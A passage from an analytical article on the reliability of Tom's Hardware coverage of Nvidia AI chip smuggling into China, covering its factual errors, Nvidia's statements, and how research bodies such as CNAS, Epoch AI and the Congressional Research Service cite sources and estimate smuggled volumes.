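In the worst passage for a researcher, Martindale described the chips that Chinese companies can buy legally as "China-only, neutered Nvidia GPUs like H20 and H100s". The H20 fits that description, but the H100 is a full-strength chip that Nvidia sold around the world, and one of the chips Hsu admitted smuggling.

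Martindale's suggestion that the H100 could get a license was better supported. The H100 matches the H200 in processing performance and has slower memory, so it also falls within the limits of the January 2026 rule. But the passage omits the H200, the chip that President Trump had approved for sale. Morales had named it correctly on the same site two weeks earlier.

Martindale also stated as fact that Nvidia had created its customer list "earlier this month", without mentioning the *Financial Times* or its unnamed sources. In an earlier article on the site, Morales had carefully presented the list as a reported claim. Martindale's timing also differed from the newspaper's account, which described checks that took place over several months.

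A quotation from Huang may also have the wrong date. Martindale wrote that Huang had said "in May" there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", and that the situation had changed since. But DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, reported a very similar remark in July 2025, so the quotation could be a year older than the story implies.

None of this shows how often the site's smuggling stories contain errors. A story that needed a correction is more likely than most to contain other mistakes, and the best-known cases aren't typical either. Even a random sample would have to be fairly large. If five of ten randomly chosen stories contained an error, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true share would be 19 to 81 percent. A few stories are more useful for learning which details to check, such as whether a dollar figure refers to orders or to goods that reached China.

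### What Nvidia has said about smuggling

An Nvidia spokesperson told Tom's Hardware for Martindale's July story that "smuggling is a nonstarter", that even small exporters and shipments face thorough review, and that diverted products would get "no service, support, or updates". The statement contains little news. Technology Magazine's *Arrests Made as Millions of Nvidia Chips Smuggled into China* quotes the same warning about support in connection with an earlier case, and the statement doesn't mention the detained employee.

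Nvidia called smuggling a "nonstarter" because buyers would get no support. This was an argument that smuggling wasn't worthwhile, rather than a denial that it happened. Smugglers had evidently found buyers anyway, since Hsu had by then admitted illegally exporting Nvidia chips with more than $50 million in funding from China. Martindale didn't compare that plea with Nvidia's statement, but he argued that Chinese demand gave others a strong incentive to smuggle chips.

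Nvidia had also dismissed a December 2025 report by The Information that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was using several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips. The Information's six unnamed sources described fake data centers set up as fronts. In its headline, Tom's Hardware attributed the claim to "unnamed sources" and quoted Nvidia's description of such reports as "far-fetched".

By the time of the China Telecom story in October 2026, Nvidia was calling smuggling "a drop in the bucket". Tom's Hardware reported in the headline that the company insisted it remained a "non-factor". This is hard to reconcile with Huang's earlier remark that there was no evidence of diversion, since Nvidia was now accepting that some smuggling takes place and disputing only the amount.

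Nvidia has an obvious interest in a low estimate, and Lava's discovery of 32 chips on one company's network doesn't show how many there are elsewhere.

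## Use of Tom's Hardware in compute governance research

Researchers in compute governance seem to cite Tom's Hardware rarely, at least on smuggling. Four documents on export controls and smuggling have 263 notes in total, and only two cite Tom's Hardware, both for a point about hardware. This sample is small and hand-picked, so it doesn't establish how common such citations are across the field.

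### The CNAS paper

Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They published the estimate in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

One of the paper's 116 notes cites Tom's Hardware. Note 52 cites Walton's story on the B200 launch to support a prediction that the gap between the chips Chinese companies can buy legally and the ones they can't will keep growing. The story is good enough for that, because the gap grows whether the B200 is four times as fast as the H100 or only 2.5 times. In the next sentence, Grunewald and Fist write that the best banned chip is about seven times as fast for AI training as the best legal one, citing an Nvidia document and two groups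 of specialist analysts. They also cite another enthusiast site, TechPowerUp, for the speed of the A800.

The papers' evidence on smuggling comes mainly from investigations by Reuters, *The Wall Street Journal*, *The New York Times*, The Information, the *Financial Times* and Bloomberg. The Information, for example, interviewed eight smugglers as well as Nvidia employees and distributors, and someone who only reads its article can't add to that evidence. In one case it reported, a Chinese company ordered about 2,400 H100s for $120 million through a broker in Malaysia. The broker helped the company set up a shell company there and rented data center space to hold the chips in case Nvidia came to inspect them. Some weeks later, the chips went to China.

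Grunewald and Fist wrote in their summary that six outlets had independently reported large-scale smuggling. In the body, they named only four that had reported large shipments to China, and the Bloomberg investigation they cited was about chips sent to Russia. Two notes credit a *Wall Street Journal* article to Reuters, so counting outlets from the notes alone gives the wrong number.

They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces themselves and found 132 listings for banned chips, though they warned that some were probably fake.

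Figures from primary documents can also be misleading. Grunewald and Fist took from Nvidia's annual report that Singapore accounted for 18 percent of the company's revenue, and treated this as a sign of diversion. Their note 59 adds Nvidia's explanation that customers used Singapore for billing and that chips shipped there made up less than 2 percent of revenue.

### Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, covers smuggling through the end of 2025 in *Diversion and resale* (2026). It expresses its results in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power.

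Its first method starts with a table of twelve cases from indictments and investigative reports. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for about nine tenths of that computing power, so the estimate depends heavily on how accurate those two allegations are.

It also depends on hardware specifications. Epoch AI's figures imply that a B200 counts as 2.5 H100s, the same ratio Walton calculated in the body of the launch story. Epoch AI estimated that the Supermicro case involved about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s. If the rest were H100s or H200s, the total is 40,000 × 2.5 + 40,000 = 140,000 H100-equivalents. Using the "4X" in Walton's headline instead would give 200,000.

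Epoch AI then adjusted the allegations downward, because some are probably false or exaggerated. It assumed that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China. For Megaspeed, it used a range of zero to 50,000 chips. The upper limit is the difference between the 136,000 GPUs that the company had reportedly imported and the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia had counted at its sites. Epoch AI also applied a general discount, assuming a median accuracy of 80 percent for the reporting.

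Epoch AI then made a much larger adjustment upward, because most smuggling probably never comes to light. It assumed that journalists and the authorities had detected about 25 percent of the smuggling, and scaled up the total accordingly. It ran simulations with random values for each of these assumptions, but using the midpoints gives a similar result. The 282,000 H100-equivalents in the table fall to about 190,000 after the discounts for Supermicro and Megaspeed, and to about 150,000 after the general discount. Dividing by 0.25 gives roughly 610,000, compared with Epoch AI's median of 530,000 for this method.

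The detection rate is mostly a guess, which Epoch AI based partly on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud. With a rate of 80 percent, the same rough calculation gives about 190,000, and with 10 percent it gives 1.5 million. Epoch AI gives the range as 10 to 80 percent in the main text but 10 to 60 percent in a note.

The second method starts from the market inside China. Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers, which it put at 38 to 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sells in a year. It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gives a median of 700,000.

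The same chip can appear in both methods, first when it leaves the legal supply chain and again when someone in China sells it. Epoch AI therefore averaged the two results instead of adding them, giving more weight to the first. Its final median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, which would be about a third of China's computing power, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI names the US Department of Justice and five of the six news organizations that Grunewald and Fist relied on (all but Reuters) as sources for its evidence. It doesn't mention Tom's Hardware.

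### Other research and government documents

The second citation of Tom's Hardware is in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress. It supports the statement that companies may be able to get round the controls by packaging several older chips together. The cited story, by Anton Shilov, is about a Huawei patent for a processor made from four smaller pieces of silicon. The briefing is right to say "may", because a patent shows that Huawei has thought of a design but doesn't show that the company can make the processor.

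The Congressional Research Service might have benefited from using the hardware press more. Relying on an article in Quartz, it wrote that Nvidia made the A800 and H800, its chips for China, by cutting the speed of the links between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. That is correct for the A800, but the H100, on which the H800 is based, had links of 900 gigabytes per second. Tom's Hardware also makes such mistakes, as Walton did with the number of links on the B200.

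The House Select Committee on China's *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026) doesn't cite Tom's Hardware in any of its 72 notes. For smuggling, the committee relied mostly on Justice Department press releases and Reuters. It still wrote that the Supermicro defendants were indicted for diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, which is much the same simplification as in the Tom's Hardware headline. Epoch AI notes that prosecutors do allege that most of the servers went there.

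C4ADS's July fact sheet, *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), does not cite Tom's Hardware in any of its ten notes. C4ADS used Chinese procurement contracts, in which the buyers themselves describe what they are buying. Under one contract, a supplier that was not an authorized Nvidia distributor was to supply four A100s to a state-owned telecommunications institute. C4ADS's longer September study also used trade and corporate records, and credited Bloomberg and *The New York Times* for information on Megaspeed's imports.

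| Document | Notes | Notes citing Tom's Hardware | What the citation supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 116 | 1 | Specification (B200) |
| Congressional Research Service | 65 | 1 | Technical point (Huawei patent) |
| House Select Committee on China | 72 | 0 | None |
| C4ADS (July fact sheet) | 10 | 0 | None |

None of these notes cites the site for a policy event or a smuggling claim. The count doesn't include any researchers who first heard of a case from Tom's Hardware and then cited the original source, as they should with a relayed report.

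Some researchers have their own industry contacts. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in March 2025, explains how Nvidia produced the A800 so quickly. Industry sources confirmed to CSIS that Nvidia had blown tiny electrical fuses on finished A100s to slow down their links to other chips. CSIS cited the *Financial Times* and the consulting firm SemiAnalysis on the chips that DeepSeek owned.

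Tang and Tran (2026) were less specific in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology. They attributed several claims about Chinese policy to "recent reporting" without naming the outlets in the text, so a reader can't tell from the wording whether one newsroom or several had confirmed a claim.

### The $1 billion figure

In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia's AI chips had been smuggled into China in about three months, after the US restricted the H20. Reuters and other outlets soon repeated the figure and credited the newspaper, so a researcher who cites three of these stories is relying on a single investigation.

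Suppose any one investigation has a 20 percent chance of being badly wrong, close to the general discount that Epoch AI applies. If three newsrooms investigate independently and agree, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or less than 1 percent. If one newsroom investigates and two others repeat its findings, the chance is still 20 percent.

Relayed reports usually name their source, so such false corroboration is fairly easy to spot. It is harder to spot when two investigations may have found the same chips. The $510 million worth of servers in the Supermicro indictment reached China in April and May 2025, within the period that the *Financial Times* covered, and the newspaper repeatedly mentioned Supermicro's products. Epoch AI warned that nobody knows how much the indictment's figure overlaps with the newspaper's, so adding them together could count some servers twice.

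C4ADS helped *The New York Times* identify twelve state-affiliated buyers of restricted chips for an August 2024 investigation, so the two are not independent sources for that finding.

Estimates of the total have the same problem, so the agreement among them is weaker evidence than it seems. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated that smugglers had brought 452,000 H100-equivalents into China, and Epoch AI noted that its own median and those of CNAS and ChinaTalk fall within one another's ranges. But ChinaTalk's analyst started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took part of its second method from the CNAS paper.

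The reporting on DeepSeek's chips comes closer to real corroboration. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters in February 2026, two months after The Information's report on smuggled Blackwells, that DeepSeek had such chips and that they were probably in a data center in Inner Mongolia. The official could have been repeating The Information's report, but the added location makes that less likely.

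### Gamers Nexus and the case for citing Tom's Hardware

Hardware outlets can also investigate smuggling themselves. In August 2025, Gamers Nexus released a film about the black market in Nvidia's AI chips, for which Steve Burke went to China and Taiwan and interviewed people involved in the trade. The film is useful evidence of how the black market works, because Burke recorded what he found there. It is much weaker evidence of how many chips are smuggled, since the people who agree to talk to a film crew may not be typical. Gamers Nexus relied on Tom's Hardware for the history of the export controls in the timeline accompanying the film.

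Researchers also have good reasons to cite the site. News stories on Tom's Hardware are free, while the *Financial Times*, The Information and *The Wall Street Journal* charge for most of their articles. A researcher can cite the original investigation and add the Tom's Hardware story for readers without a subscription. The site also publishes quickly, which helps anyone tracking new chips and arrests. Its writers can explain a specification that a general reporter might copy from a press release.

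Tom's Hardware sometimes also obtains statements from companies, and it is the right source to cite for those. On December 25, 2025, it added a statement from Nvidia to its article on Megaspeed. Nvidia said that it had repeatedly visited Megaspeed's facilities, that the GPUs were where they were supposed to be, and that it had seen "no evidence of diversion". The statement bears directly on the 50,000 missing chips, the second-largest entry in Epoch AI's table, but it doesn't settle whether they were diverted. Nvidia has an interest in the answer, and the Malaysian broker in The Information's investigation had rented data center space so that the chips would be there if Nvidia's inspectors came.
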